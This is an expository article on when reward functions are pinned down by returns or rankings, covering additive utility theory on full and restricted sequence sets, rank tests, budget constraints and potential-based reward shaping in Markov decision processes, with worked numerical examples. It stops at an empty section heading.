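# Why restricted trajectory sets leave rewards open to potential-based shaping as well as per-period constants

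## Additive scores for sequences and when two scores rank alike

An additive score rates a sequence of events by giving each period a number and adding them up. Economists rate streams of yearly income this way, and the same kind of sum is the objective in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards how to act over many steps. Scores that give the separate periods different numbers can still rank all whole sequences the same way. This matters in reward learning, where a program infers rewards from human behaviour or judgements because people find it hard to write the rewards down reliably. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogued which reward functions fit several common kinds of data equally well, even with unlimited data.

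If every outcome of one period can occur with every outcome of the others, two additive scores that agree on all sequences, up to a common scale, differ only by a constant in each period. If the world's dynamics rule out some combinations, the scores may differ in other ways too. For trajectories that share a starting state, these include potential-based shaping, a way of altering rewards that dates from 1999.

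### States, rewards and returns

The usual model is a Markov decision process. In each period the world is in some *state*, an agent takes an *action*, and the world moves to a next state, possibly with an element of chance. The triple of state, action and next state is a *transition*, and a *reward function* R attaches a number R(s, a, s′) to each transition. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions from start to end. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards along it, usually with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

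G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ·R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Setting γ = 1 gives the plain sum. Skalse and colleagues treat trajectories as infinite and represent an ending as a terminal state, where the process stays and every further reward is zero, so the formula also covers finite sequences.

A courier starts at a depot and has two moves to reach the harbour, going through either the market or the station. The courier earns 2 for moving from the depot to the market and 5 for moving from the market to the harbour. The station route earns 4 for the first move and 3 for the second. Without discounting, both routes have a return of 7. With γ = 0.9, the market route has a return of 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 and the station route has a return of 4 + 0.9 × 3 = 6.7, so the station route ranks higher because more of its reward comes early.

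The *feasible set* consists of the trajectories that the dynamics allow from the permitted start states. The courier's feasible set contains two trajectories. A *period outcome* is whatever the reward of one period depends on. Here it is a transition, while in simpler models it is the state alone or the state and the action.

### Full products

A set of sequences is *rectangular*, or a full product, if it contains every combination of the period outcomes that occur in it. *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (Fishburn, 1970) has an example with two dinners, steak or chicken tonight and steak or chicken tomorrow. All four pairs are possible, so the set is rectangular. The courier's set has two possible first moves and two possible second moves, but it is not rectangular because a courier who has just arrived at the market cannot set out from the station, which rules out some of the four combinations.

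Now suppose that someone alters the rewards by adding d_t(x) to the reward of period t whenever the outcome in that period is x. The alteration is an *invisible change* if it shifts the return of every feasible trajectory by the same amount C:

d₀(x₀) + γ·d₁(x₁) + γ²·d₂(x₂) + … = C for every feasible sequence (x₀, x₁, x₂, …).

A *per-period constant*, a number added to one period's reward whatever the outcome, is always an invisible change. On a rectangular set, the only invisible changes are per-period constants and their combinations. To see why, suppose outcomes a and b can both occur in period t. Some feasible sequence has a in period t, and because the set is rectangular, replacing a with b and keeping every other period fixed gives another feasible sequence. Both sequences satisfy the equation above with the same C, and their left-hand sides differ only in the term for period t, so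 γᵗ·d_t(a) = γᵗ·d_t(b) and therefore d_t(a) = d_t(b). This holds for any two outcomes that can occur in period t, so d_t is a constant.

With T periods, there are therefore T independent invisible changes. If the returns must stay exactly the same, the discounted constants must sum to zero, which leaves T − 1.

For example, suppose steak is worth 5 tonight and 4 tomorrow, and chicken is worth 2 tonight and 3 tomorrow, with no discounting. The totals are 9 for steak twice, 8 for steak then chicken, 6 for chicken then steak, and 5 for chicken twice. Adding 10 to both of tonight's values and subtracting 10 from both of tomorrow's leaves all four totals unchanged. Adding 1 only to tonight's value for steak would raise just the two totals that begin with steak, so someone who saw the totals could detect the change.

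The proof uses rectangularity only when it replaces a by b, and this step fails for the courier. If the first move ends at the station instead of the market, the second move can no longer be from the market to the harbour.

The argument extends at once to scores that agree only up to scale. Write u_t for the discounted reward of period t under one score and v_t for the same thing under another. If the second total always equals a times the first plus a constant, with a > 0, then v_t − a·u_t is an invisible change (counting the discount as part of the numbers), and on a rectangular set this gives

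v_t = a·u_t + b_t,

with one scale factor a for all periods and a separate constant b_t for each. Fishburn states the uniqueness of additive utilities in exactly this form. The classical sources are Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, a discussion paper that became a book chapter in 1960, and the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky (1971).

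Those authors tackled a harder problem than the short proof above, which takes the totals as given. They started with only a ranking of the sequences and asked when it has an additive score. Often it has none. In Fishburn's example, a diner who likes variety prefers steak tonight if tomorrow's dinner is chicken, but chicken tonight if tomorrow's dinner is steak. No additive score can represent this ranking, because it would have to rate steak tonight both above and below chicken tonight.

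When an additive score exists, the classical theorems recover its scale from the ranking alone, but they assume a rich supply of outcomes. Debreu required a continuous ranking over outcomes that form a connected space, roughly one without gaps. Krantz and colleagues replaced continuity with algebraic conditions, mainly solvability, which means that a difference in one period can be offset exactly by some difference in another. Wakker (1988) compared the two approaches in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* and concluded that the algebraic one gives more general results.

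Fishburn's account of the algebraic theory shows where the scale comes from. We fix one small improvement in the second period and find the improvement in the first period that exactly makes up for losing it. Starting from that better level, we find the next first-period improvement that makes up for the same loss, and so on. These first-period improvements are therefore all worth the same amount, so they mark equal steps on the scale. The Archimedean axiom ensures that no outcome lies infinitely many steps away. Only the unit and the zero point of each period are then left to choose. If steak and chicken are the only outcomes, there may be none that exactly makes up for the loss, in which case this construction cannot start.

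### Exact returns, lotteries and bare rankings

So the freedom in the rewards depends on both the shape of the feasible set and what an observer learns about the returns. To keep these two apart, it helps to distinguish three kinds of information.

The most informative kind of observation is *exact returns*, where the observer sees each trajectory together with its numerical total. In reward learning, the observer would watch an episode and see its score. The only reward changes the observer cannot then detect are those that leave every return the same.

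A *ranking of lotteries* gives slightly less information. A lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories, and the observer learns which of any two lotteries has the higher expected return. By a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, this fixes the returns up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. Suppose four trajectories have returns 0, 1, 3 and 7. The trajectory with return 3 is exactly as good as a lottery that gives the best trajectory with probability 3/7 and the worst with probability 4/7. For the trajectory with return 1, these probabilities are 1/7 and 6/7. In any other score that ranks the lotteries the same way, the worst and best trajectories can have any values as long as the best is higher, but the trajectories with returns 1 and 3 must lie 1/7 and 3/7 of the way from worst to best.

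For rectangular sets, Fishburn combined lotteries with additivity and again obtained v_t = a·u_t + b_t, without needing a rich supply of outcomes. He also showed that additivity requires a person who ranks lotteries by expected utility to be indifferent between gambles that offer the same odds in each year taken separately. For example, suppose one gamble gives an even chance of earning $5,000 in both of two years or $100,000 in both, and another gives an even chance of $5,000 then $100,000 or $100,000 then $5,000. An additive score must rate these gambles equally, but Fishburn suspected that many people would prefer the second. This is a reason to doubt that people's preferences over incomes are additive, but it does not affect the uniqueness result, which applies only to additive preferences.

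A *bare ranking* is the order of the trajectories themselves, with no lotteries and no numbers. If four trajectories have returns 0, 1, 3 and 7, scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give the same order, and so do scores of 0, 5, 6 and 100, yet no change of scale and constant turns one of these lists into another. This freedom does not depend on missing combinations. If each trajectory lasts a single period, the feasible set is a list of four outcomes, which is trivially rectangular. Its only invisible changes are constants, but the bare ranking still leaves open how the two middle trajectories are spaced between the lowest and the highest.

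The same is true of longer sequences. In the dinner example, steak is worth 3 more than chicken tonight and 1 more tomorrow. Raising tonight's premium for steak from 3 to 100 doesn't change the order of the four dinner plans. We can infer from the ranking only that both premiums are positive and that tonight's is larger.

In Fishburn's treatment of finite sets, each strict preference becomes a linear inequality in the unknown numbers and each tie becomes a linear equation. If a list of numbers satisfies finitely many strict inequalities, so does every list close enough to it. Strict preferences alone therefore can't make the numbers unique, and ties are needed. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* relates uniqueness on finite sets to the indifference comparisons that yield linearly independent equations. One tie is enough for the dinners, because if steak then chicken is exactly as good as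 chicken then steak, the two premiums are equal, and the numbers are fixed up to a common scale and a constant per evening.

Skalse and colleagues have an exact result for exact returns and another for rankings of lotteries, but for the bare ranking of trajectories they give only a list of changes that certainly leave it intact, and they point out that there may be others. They also found that noisy comparisons can be more informative than noiseless ones. A common model in reward learning has a person choose trajectory 2 over trajectory 1 with probability

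exp(β·G₂) / (exp(β·G₁) + exp(β·G₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. The logarithm of the odds is then β·(G₂ − G₁), so someone who knows β and sees the same comparison often enough can work out the gap between the returns from the rate of mistakes. The conclusion leans heavily on that particular form of noise and on unlimited data.

A ranking alone can leave slack in a finite set of any shape, which would obscure the effect of missing combinations. Unless otherwise stated, the following cases are therefore about which rewards are compatible with given returns up to scale and a constant.

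### Potential-based shaping

Programmers in reinforcement learning often add extra rewards to help a program learn faster, for example a small bonus for each step towards a goal. Careless additions change what the program ends up doing. If steps towards the goal earn a bonus and steps away from it cost nothing, walking in circles pays. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this sort to the form of the added reward and proposed a form that avoids them. Choose a function Φ, the *potential*, that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward of every transition by

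R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential may be any function of the state, though Skalse and colleagues require it to be zero at terminal states. Ng and his co-authors also gave methods for building potentials from the distance to a goal or from a series of subgoals.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that potential-based shaping always preserves the optimal policy, the rule for choosing actions that maximises expected return. It also contains a converse, that any other added reward may lead to a suboptimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment. Within a single known environment, a wider class of changes preserves the optimal policies, and Skalse and colleagues later characterised that class in full. Preserving the optimal policy is a weaker condition than preserving the return of every trajectory up to a common shift. Potential-based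 shaping also meets the stronger condition when all trajectories share a start state, because the potentials of the states in between cancel.

In the courier example, suppose γ is still 0.9, the market has a potential of 10 and the other three places have a potential of zero. The move from depot to market now earns 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, and the move from market to harbour earns 5 − 10 = −5. The return of the market route is 11 + 0.9 × (−5) = 6.5, the same as before, and the station route still returns 6.7 because none of its rewards has changed. But the reward for one of the two possible first moves has risen by 9 while the other is unchanged. A per-period constant could not do this, because it would change both by the same amount.

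## Menus of sequences with some combinations missing

The courier's two missing combinations of moves allow a change in rewards that per-period constants cannot produce. Other sets of sequences can lack a far larger share of their combinations and still allow only per-period constants. This section considers only outcomes that appear in some feasible sequence, and it includes the discount in the rewards, so every return is a sum of rewards.

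### Two periods

If the diner in Fishburn's example can also order fish, three dishes on each of two evenings give nine dinner plans. The restaurant then withdraws some of them. The remaining plans form a graph with six nodes, one for each dish on each evening, and a link between a dish tonight and a dish tomorrow if the restaurant still offers that pair.

If an invisible change adds d₀(x) to dish x tonight and d₁(y) to dish y tomorrow, every link between an x and a y gives an equation d₀(x) + d₁(y) = C, with the same C each time. So two of tonight's dishes that link to the same dish tomorrow have the same d₀, and two of tomorrow's dishes that link to the same dish tonight have the same d₁. These equalities carry over along any path of links, so if the graph is connected (a path joins any two nodes), d₀ and d₁ are constants.

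If the graph has separate pieces, we can choose one piece, add c to the reward of each of its dishes tonight, and subtract c from the reward of each of its dishes tomorrow. Every available plan lies inside a single piece, so each plan's total stays the same. A graph with k pieces has k − 1 independent invisible changes beyond the per-period constants, and we call this number the *extra freedom* of the set. The courier's two routes form two pieces, so their extra freedom is one.

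Connecting six nodes takes at least five links, so the menu can shrink from nine plans to five and still connect them. One such menu offers every plan with steak on at least one evening. As before, steak is worth 5 tonight and 4 tomorrow, and chicken is worth 2 and 3. Suppose fish is worth 4 and 1. Steak on both evenings totals 9. Replacing tonight's steak with chicken lowers the total to 6, and replacing it with fish lowers it to 8, so tonight steak is worth 3 more than chicken and 1 more than fish. Replacing tomorrow's steak gives 8 with chicken and 6 with fish, so tomorrow steak is worth 1 more than chicken and 3 more than fish. The totals therefore determine the differences between dishes on each evening, leaving only a constant per evening undetermined.

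Another menu of five plans lets people combine steak and chicken freely but offers fish only to those who eat it on both evenings. Fish then forms a piece of its own. Its total of 5 could be 4 + 1 or 104 − 99, and no other plan includes fish, so the menu can't determine the split. As long as every dish stays available on both evenings, a menu of four plans or fewer always leaves some split undetermined like this, and a menu of six or more never does. With five plans, it depends on which ones the restaurant withdrew.

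The plans missing from a five-plan menu would also have tested whether the totals are additive. On the full menu, additivity requires the totals for steak twice and chicken twice to have the same sum as those for steak then chicken and chicken then steak, and they do, since 9 + 5 = 8 + 6. Kłopotowski, Nadkarni and Bhaskara Rao proved in *When is f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)?* that a list of totals has an additive score if and only if it satisfies every equation of this type, in which each outcome appears on each evening equally often on both sides. The menu with steak on at least one evening yields no such equation, so any five totals on it have an additive score, even those of Fishburn's variety-loving diner.

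Statisticians use the same connectivity test. In *Optimal Estimation of Two-Way Effects under Limited Mobility* (2025), the nodes are students and teachers, and a link means that the teacher taught the student. If the graph is connected, the data can separate student effects from teacher effects, apart from a free constant. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) study the same problem on leaderboards for AI agents, where a score depends on both a language model and a scaffold, the software through which the model acts. On one programming benchmark in their data, 13 models and 2 scaffolds occur in only 14 pairs, the smallest number that can connect 15 nodes. Exactly one model must therefore have run with both scaffolds, so an additive comparison of the scaffolds from that benchmark alone depends entirely on that model's scores. Hardy and colleagues warn that a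 Bayesian model can still produce estimates where the links are weak, but its prior assumptions cannot replace evidence that connects separate parts of the graph.

### Three periods and the rank test

Suppose a person works (1) or rests (0) on each of three days, which gives eight possible schedules. Two sets of four schedules behave very differently. The parity set contains the schedules with an even number of working days: 000, 011, 101 and 110. The repetition set contains the schedules in which day 2 repeats day 1: 000, 001, 110 and 111.

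Let p, q and r be the amounts that an invisible change adds to work, relative to rest, on days 1, 2 and 3. In the parity set, comparing each of the other schedules with 000 gives

q + r = 0, p + r = 0, p + q = 0.

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives 2r = 0, so r is zero, and therefore so are p and q. Only per-period constants are undetectable. The same arithmetic recovers the difference in reward between work and rest on each day from the totals. If 011, 101 and 110 are worth 8, 7 and 5 more than resting throughout, work is worth 2, 3 and 5 more than rest on the first, second and third days.

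In the repetition set, the comparisons with 000 give

r = 0, p + q = 0, p + q + r = 0.

These equations leave p free, with q = −p. We can add any number c to the reward for work on day 1 and subtract it from the reward for work on day 2 without changing any total. If working on both days is worth 5 more than resting on both, the split could be 2 and 3 or 50 and −45.

Links between outcomes no longer determine whether the rewards are unique. In the parity set, the rewards are unique even though no two schedules differ on only one day, so the replacement step in the full-product argument never applies. In the repetition set, linking all outcomes that occur in the same schedule gives a connected graph, but the rewards are not unique. The graph is connected because rest on day 3 occurs both with work and with rest on the other days. Kłopotowski and colleagues used this set to show that a description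 by links that works for two periods fails for three.

A test that works for any number of periods uses a matrix with one row for each sequence and one column for each outcome in each period. An entry is 1 if the sequence contains the outcome and 0 otherwise. For the repetition set, the matrix is:

| Schedule | Day 1 rest | Day 1 work | Day 2 rest | Day 2 work | Day 3 rest | Day 3 work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
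| 000 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying the matrix by a column of reward changes gives the resulting change in each return. With T periods, T − 1 independent combinations of per-period constants leave every return alone. If N is the total number of outcomes, counted separately for each period, the rank of the matrix (the largest number of rows of which none is a weighted sum of the others) is therefore at most N − T + 1, a bound that Kłopotowski and colleagues derived. Each further independent invisible change lowers the rank by one, which gives

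extra freedom = (N − T + 1) − rank.

The rewards are unique up to per-period constants exactly when the rank equals N − T + 1. Both sets of schedules have six outcomes and three periods, so the rank must be 4. The parity set has rank 4, but the repetition set has rank 3 because the last row of its matrix equals the second plus the third minus the first.

A set therefore needs at least N − T + 1 sequences, and that many can suffice. Kłopotowski and colleagues constructed such a set by taking one sequence and varying one period at a time. With ten outcomes in each of ten periods, this selects 91 of the ten billion combinations, and the rewards are unique. If we instead keep every combination in which period 2 repeats period 1, a billion sequences remain, but the extra freedom is 9. So uniqueness depends mainly on which sequences are missing, rather than how many.

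Small sets can still mislead someone who wrongly assumes that returns are additive. In the design of experiments, the parity set is a standard way to halve the number of runs. *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a handbook page from the US standards institute NIST, explains that this makes the effect of the third factor inseparable from an interaction between the first two. Suppose that working on both of the first two days lowers the person's total by an extra 2. The premium for 110 falls from 5 to 3, and the arithmetic above gives 1, 2 and 6 for the three days instead of 2, 3 and 5. These numbers fit the four totals perfectly, so the mistake can't be detected from the totals. The repetition set has a more basic fault. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, illustrates it with a chemical experiment in which every hot run uses 1.0% catalyst and every cooler run 1.5%, so nobody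 can tell whether the temperature or the catalyst changed the yield.

Even unique rewards can be very sensitive to errors in the totals. In *Geometry of good sets in n-fold Cartesian product*, Kłopotowski, Nadkarni and Bhaskara Rao compared sets where rewards can match any list of totals, as they can for the five-plan menu with steak. With two periods, an error of 1 in one sequence's total shifts no reward by more than 1 if we hold one of that sequence's rewards fixed. With three periods, they found a set in which the error keeps doubling. A new first-period reward and a new second-period reward each shift by as much as an earlier third-period reward did, and the next third-period reward has to shift by twice as much to offset both. After 31 sequences, an error of 1 in the first total has shifted the last reward by 1,024.

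### Continuous outcomes

If the outcomes are amounts, such as income in each year, there are infinitely many sequences, so the argument uses small boxes instead of the matrix. A set of sequences is *open* if every sequence in it has a small box around it, a full product of intervals, that is contained in the set. Within each box, an invisible change can add only a constant to each period's reward. The change in a period's reward is therefore constant near each possible amount, and if the possible amounts in that period form an interval, it is the same for all of them.

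If the total reward of every sequence in a connected open set is known, only per-period constants are thus left undetermined, even when the set fills very little of the full product. Suppose income falls every year for ten years, with the same range of possible incomes each year. These sequences make up only 1/10! of all combinations by volume, or one part in 3,628,800, but their totals still determine each year's rewards up to a constant.

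If only a ranking is known, the shape of the set matters more. Wakker (1991) recalls in *Additive Representations on Rank-Ordered Sets* that Krantz and colleagues had listed additive measurement on subsets of products among their open problems. In the second part of the study, Wakker (1993) showed that one approach to this problem can fail, and found versions of it in several published papers. The approach is to cover the set with overlapping boxes, use the classical theorems to find an additive score on each box, and then stretch and shift each new score to agree with the earlier ones until the scores cover the whole set.

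Chateauneuf and Wakker (1993), in *From local to global additive representation*, worked out when it succeeds. They considered an open set and a continuous ranking that rises with each period's outcome. They assumed that around every sequence there is a box on which some additive score represents the ranking. A single additive score then represents the ranking on the whole set, and it is unique up to scale and constants, if three things are connected:

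1. the interior of the set, which for an open set is the set itself;
2. every slice of the interior that holds one period's outcome fixed;
3. every indifference class in the interior, meaning all sequences that are exactly as good as a given one.

A connected interior ensures that the patching reaches every part of the set, and the condition on slices prevents two distant boxes from requiring different values for the same reward. One of Wakker's examples shows such a conflict on a U-shaped set. The first amount runs from 0 to 3 in the left arm, from 2 to 5 in the base and from 4 to 7 in the right arm. The second amount runs from −1 to 2 in both arms and from −3 to 0 in the base. The score is x₁ + x₂ everywhere, except that it is x₁ + 2x₂ in the right arm where x₂ is above zero. This score is additive on the base combined with either arm. On the whole U, however, the reward for a second amount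 of 1 would have to be both 1 and 2. The slice with x₂ = 1 has a part in each arm and nothing in between, so no chain of boxes along it can carry the scale from one arm to the other.

The condition on indifference classes deals with a different failure, which Chateauneuf and Wakker illustrate by citing another of Wakker's examples. The example uses sequences of three amounts, drawn from two boxes. In the left box the first amount runs from −18 to 0 and the other two from −18 to 9. In the right box the first amount runs from 0 to 18 and the other two from −18 to 0, so the boxes meet along part of a face. We rank sequences by their sum, except that in the left box any part of the sum above 9 counts only half.

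This gives the same order as the plain sum within either box. The boxes share many values of the second and third amounts, so an additive score for the whole set would need the same scale in both and would have to rank all sequences by their plain sum. But (−1, 8, 8) has a sum of 15, which counts as 12, so it ranks equally with (16, −2, −2), whose plain sum is only 12. Their indifference class has one part in each box, with no path between the parts. The interior and all the slices are connected, so only the third condition fails.

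Segal (1992), in *Additively separable representations on non-convex sets*, had already identified connected slices and connected indifference curves as the two main requirements. According to Chateauneuf and Wakker, Segal's result covers three or more periods with numerical outcomes, and theirs also covers two periods and more general ordered outcomes. Wakker had proved the result for all but the best and worst sequences in rank-ordered sets, where outcomes never improve from one period to the next. Fishburn (1971), in *Additive representations of real-valued functions on subsets of product sets*, had studied the version of the problem in which the totals are given. Chateauneuf and Wakker credit Jaffray (1974) with necessary and sufficient conditions for an additive score on countable sets, which Fishburn extended in 1992.

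An additive score that is finite inside a set can become infinite on its boundary. Suppose the score is log x₁ + log x₂ on a region that touches the axes only at (0, 0). A continuous ranking can place (0, 0) last, but the additive score would be minus infinity there. Chateauneuf and Wakker extended their theorem to boundary sequences that are limits of interior ones, under further conditions that rule out such infinite values.

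### A fixed budget

An equality constraint leaves the set with no interior. Suppose a person must spend exactly B over T days, so that x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T = B. Changing one day's spending alone breaks the budget, so no box fits inside the set. The patching argument needs such a box to start from, so it fails. The boundary version of the theorem doesn't apply either, because no spending plan is a limit of interior ones.

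This set also has an invisible change that is not a per-period constant. If we add c·x_t to the reward of every day t, each return rises by

c·x₁ + c·x₂ + … + c·x_T = c·B,

which is the same for every plan. For example, let the budget be 6 over three days and let the reward for spending x on any day be 20x − x². Spending 2 a day returns 108, and spending everything on the first day returns 84. With c = −20, the reward becomes −x² and the returns become −12 and −36. The gap is 24 in both cases. Under the original rewards more spending on a given day is always better, and under the altered rewards it is always worse. Someone who sees only plans that use the whole budget can learn that the person prefers to spread the spending, but not whether spending is pleasant.

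With three or more days and rewards that vary continuously with spending, this is the only extra freedom. If an amount h moves from one day to another and the other days stay the same, an invisible change to the rewards must still shift the return by C. Spending h more must therefore change the added reward by the same amount on both days. A third day can absorb the difference, so this holds for any starting amounts the budget allows. The effect of an extra h then depends only on h, which makes each day's added reward a straight line, since it is continuous. All days must have the same slope, c, and only the constants can differ.

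With two days, we have far more freedom to change the rewards. Each amount on day 1 occurs with exactly one amount on day 2, so the graph of links consists of infinitely many separate pairs. We can add any function h(x₁) to the first day's reward and subtract h(B − x₂) from the second day's.

The rank test gives the same answer when spending comes in whole units. A budget of 2 over three days allows six plans: 200, 020, 002, 110, 101 and 011. With three possible amounts on each of three days, the test requires a rank of 9 − 3 + 1 = 7, but the six plans have rank 6, so the extra freedom is one. If the person may also leave money unspent, the extra freedom disappears, because adding c·x_t then raises the return by c times the total spent, which varies between plans.

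Theorems for rankings on sets without interior came much later. The usual independence axiom requires that a preference between two outcomes in one period not depend on what happens in the others. Qin and Rommeswinkel (2017), in *Conditionally additive utility representations*, pointed out that this axiom rules nothing out for two shares that must sum to 1, because fixing one share fixes the other and leaves nothing to compare. They replaced it with a condition on pairs. For example, if a person has 6 units to spend over four days, their preferred way to divide 4 units between the first two days must not depend on how the other 2 are divided between the last two.

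With a further condition that puts the different pairs on a common scale, they obtained an additive score for shares that sum to 1. They believed their theorem was the first of its kind for a set without an interior. *Additive representations on a simplex* (2022), a later article co-written by Qin, likewise notes that existing characterisations all required an interior. The 2017 theorem establishes that an additive score exists, but the score's component functions cannot be unique up to scale and constants, because adding c times the share to each one raises every total by c.

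## Routes from one starting state with a reward on each step

A fixed budget links all the days through one total, whereas movement between states links neighbouring periods, because each step must begin where the last one ended. The courier's two routes were the smallest case. In a larger example, a traveller leaves a state called start, goes to A or B, then to C or D, and finishes at a state called end. A and B each lead to both C and D, so there are four routes, and each of the eight possible transitions has its own reward.

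The first period has two possible transitions, the second has four and the third has two, which makes 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations. Only four are feasible, because the middle transition determines the other two. For example, a traveller who moves from A to D must have come from start to A and must go on from D to end.

The table gives one set of rewards for this graph and two altered versions, with the returns at γ = 0.5. For example, the original return through A and C is 4 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 6.

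| | Original | Φ(A) = 6, Φ(C) = 4 | Φ = best return from each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| start → A | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| start → B | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| A → C | 2 | −2 | −6 |
| A → D | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B → C | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| B → D | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C → end | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D → end | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| **Return through A and C** | 6 | 6 | −3 |
| **Return through A and D** | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| **Return through B and C** | 7 | 7 | −2 |
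| **Return through B and D** | 8 | 8 | −1 |

Both altered versions come from potential-based shaping. One uses a potential of 6 at A, 4 at C and 0 elsewhere. This potential changes five of the eight rewards and turns the reward for moving from A to C into a penalty, yet every return stays the same.

The other version uses the highest return the traveller can still collect from each state: 9 at start, 10 at A, 12 at B, 4 at C and 8 at D. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) starts from this choice because it makes the reward zero for every optimal move and negative for every other move. All four returns fall by 9, so their order and the gaps between them stay the same. The original rewards seem to describe a traveller who collects something at every step, and the altered ones a traveller who is penalised for each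 wrong turn, but nobody could tell the two apart from the gaps between the returns.

### The telescoping sum

In period t, shaping adds γ·Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) to the reward, and the return multiplies this by γᵗ. Over three steps the additions come to

[γ·Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²·Φ(s₂) − γ·Φ(s₁)] + [γ³·Φ(s₃) − γ²·Φ(s₂)] = γ³·Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential is added when the traveller arrives at a state and subtracted when the traveller leaves it. These terms cancel, so the discounted shaping terms over T steps sum to γᵀ·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

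*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares potential-based shaping with lifting a weight, where the energy needed depends on the two heights and not on the path between them. With shaping, the length of the path also matters because of the discount.

All four routes begin at the same state, so the term −Φ(s₀) shifts every return equally and leaves the differences between them unchanged. An observer who knows the exact returns can detect even an equal shift, so in that case Φ(s₀) must be zero unless the last term offsets it. With several start states, the potential could raise some returns and lower others. The same problem arises when people compare clips that begin in different states.

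The term γᵀ·Φ(s_T) does not affect the differences in return between trajectories in three cases. The first is when all trajectories reach the same final state after the same number of steps, as they do here. The second is when the potential is zero at every state where a trajectory can end. The third is when trajectories go on forever, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, because the term then tends to zero.

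An early cut-off can break all of these conditions. If an experimenter stops the traveller after two steps, the routes through B to C and through B to D both return 6 under the original rewards. With the potential of 4 at C, the first returns 7 and the second still returns 6, because the traveller has received the bonus for reaching C but has not taken the next step, which would subtract it. Müller and Kudenko therefore require a potential of zero even in the last state before a time limit ends the episode.

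The shaping must also use the same discount as the return. Without discounting, the original rewards give a return of 18 for both routes that pass through D. The rewards shaped for γ = 0.5, with potentials at A and C, give 15 for the route through A and D and 18 for the route through B and D. Shaping that is undetectable at γ = 0.5 therefore shows up in the undiscounted returns.

The cancellation does not need a constant discount factor, however, as long as rewards may vary by date. If the return gives period t any positive weight w_t, then adding

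(w_{t+1}/w_t)·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its transitions has the same effect. With hyperbolic discounting, which gives period t a weight such as 1/(1 + t) and fits human choices better in many experiments, the multipliers are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on.

This concerns returns summed from the start. The behaviour of someone who discounts hyperbolically is harder to analyse because they may re-plan along the way. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe someone who buys a gym membership intending to exercise but, once a member, prefers to go home. They proved, for two models of such people, that behaviour determines the reward up to a generalised kind of shaping, which has no simple formula and must be computed backwards from the end of the episode.

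### Why every invisible change is a shaping

Shaping leaves the differences between returns unchanged. It is also the only change to the rewards that does so, both on this graph and on any other with a single start state.

Let d be the change to each transition's reward, and suppose that it shifts every return by the same amount K. A traveller can reach C through A or through B, and both routes then finish with the same step:

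d(start → A) + γ·d(A → C) + γ²·d(C → end) = K,

d(start → B) + γ·d(B → C) + γ²·d(C → end) = K.

Subtracting one equation from the other removes the final step, so the accumulated change when the traveller reaches C is the same on both routes.

Any two paths that reach state s at date t can continue in the same way, because the possible continuations depend only on s. Both completed trajectories shift by K, and the shared continuation contributes equally to both shifts, so the change in accumulated reward up to date t must be the same on both paths. This change depends only on the state and the date, so we can call it D_t(s).

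This accumulated change gives us the potential. Define

Φ_t(s) = D_t(s)/γᵗ.

One more step, from s to s′, adds γᵗ·d_t(s, s′) to the accumulated change:

D_{t+1}(s′) = D_t(s) + γᵗ·d_t(s, s′).

Dividing by γᵗ and rearranging gives

d_t(s, s′) = γ·Φ_{t+1}(s′) − Φ_t(s),

which is potential-based shaping with a potential that may depend on the date. It is zero at the start and equals K/γᵀ at every final state.

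Skalse and colleagues prove a version of this for infinite trajectories, but they build the potential from the rewards after a state rather than before it. On the traveller's graph, the two methods give different potentials for the same change. In the last column of the table, the rewards after C add up to 4 before the change and 0 afterwards, so their method gives C a potential of 4. The method based on earlier rewards divides the accumulated change on the way to C, −8, by γ² = 0.25, which gives C a potential of −32.

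The two potentials differ by 9 at the start, by 18 at A and B, and by 36 at C and D. This difference doubles at each date, so when γ = 0.5 it adds nothing to any reward (0.5 × 18 − 9 = 0 and 0.5 × 36 − 18 = 0), and both methods produce the same rewards. When rewards do not vary by date, looking forward has the advantage that the potential needs no date, because the sum of the rewards after a state does not depend on when the traveller got there.

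Jenner and colleagues found a local test for shaping that doesn't require adding up whole routes. It uses pairs of two-step paths with the same beginning and the same end, which they call diamonds. The traveller's graph has four diamonds, which run from start to C, from start to D, from A to end and from B to end. A change to the rewards is a shaping if, in every diamond, it changes the total reward of both paths by the same amount.

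The proof needs a graph in which any two transitions out of one state can continue to a common state one step later. Without the transitions from A to D and from B to C, the two remaining routes stay separate until they meet at the end, so there are no diamonds and every reward change passes the test. But adding 1 to the reward for the transition from start to A raises the return of only one route.

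### How much freedom there is

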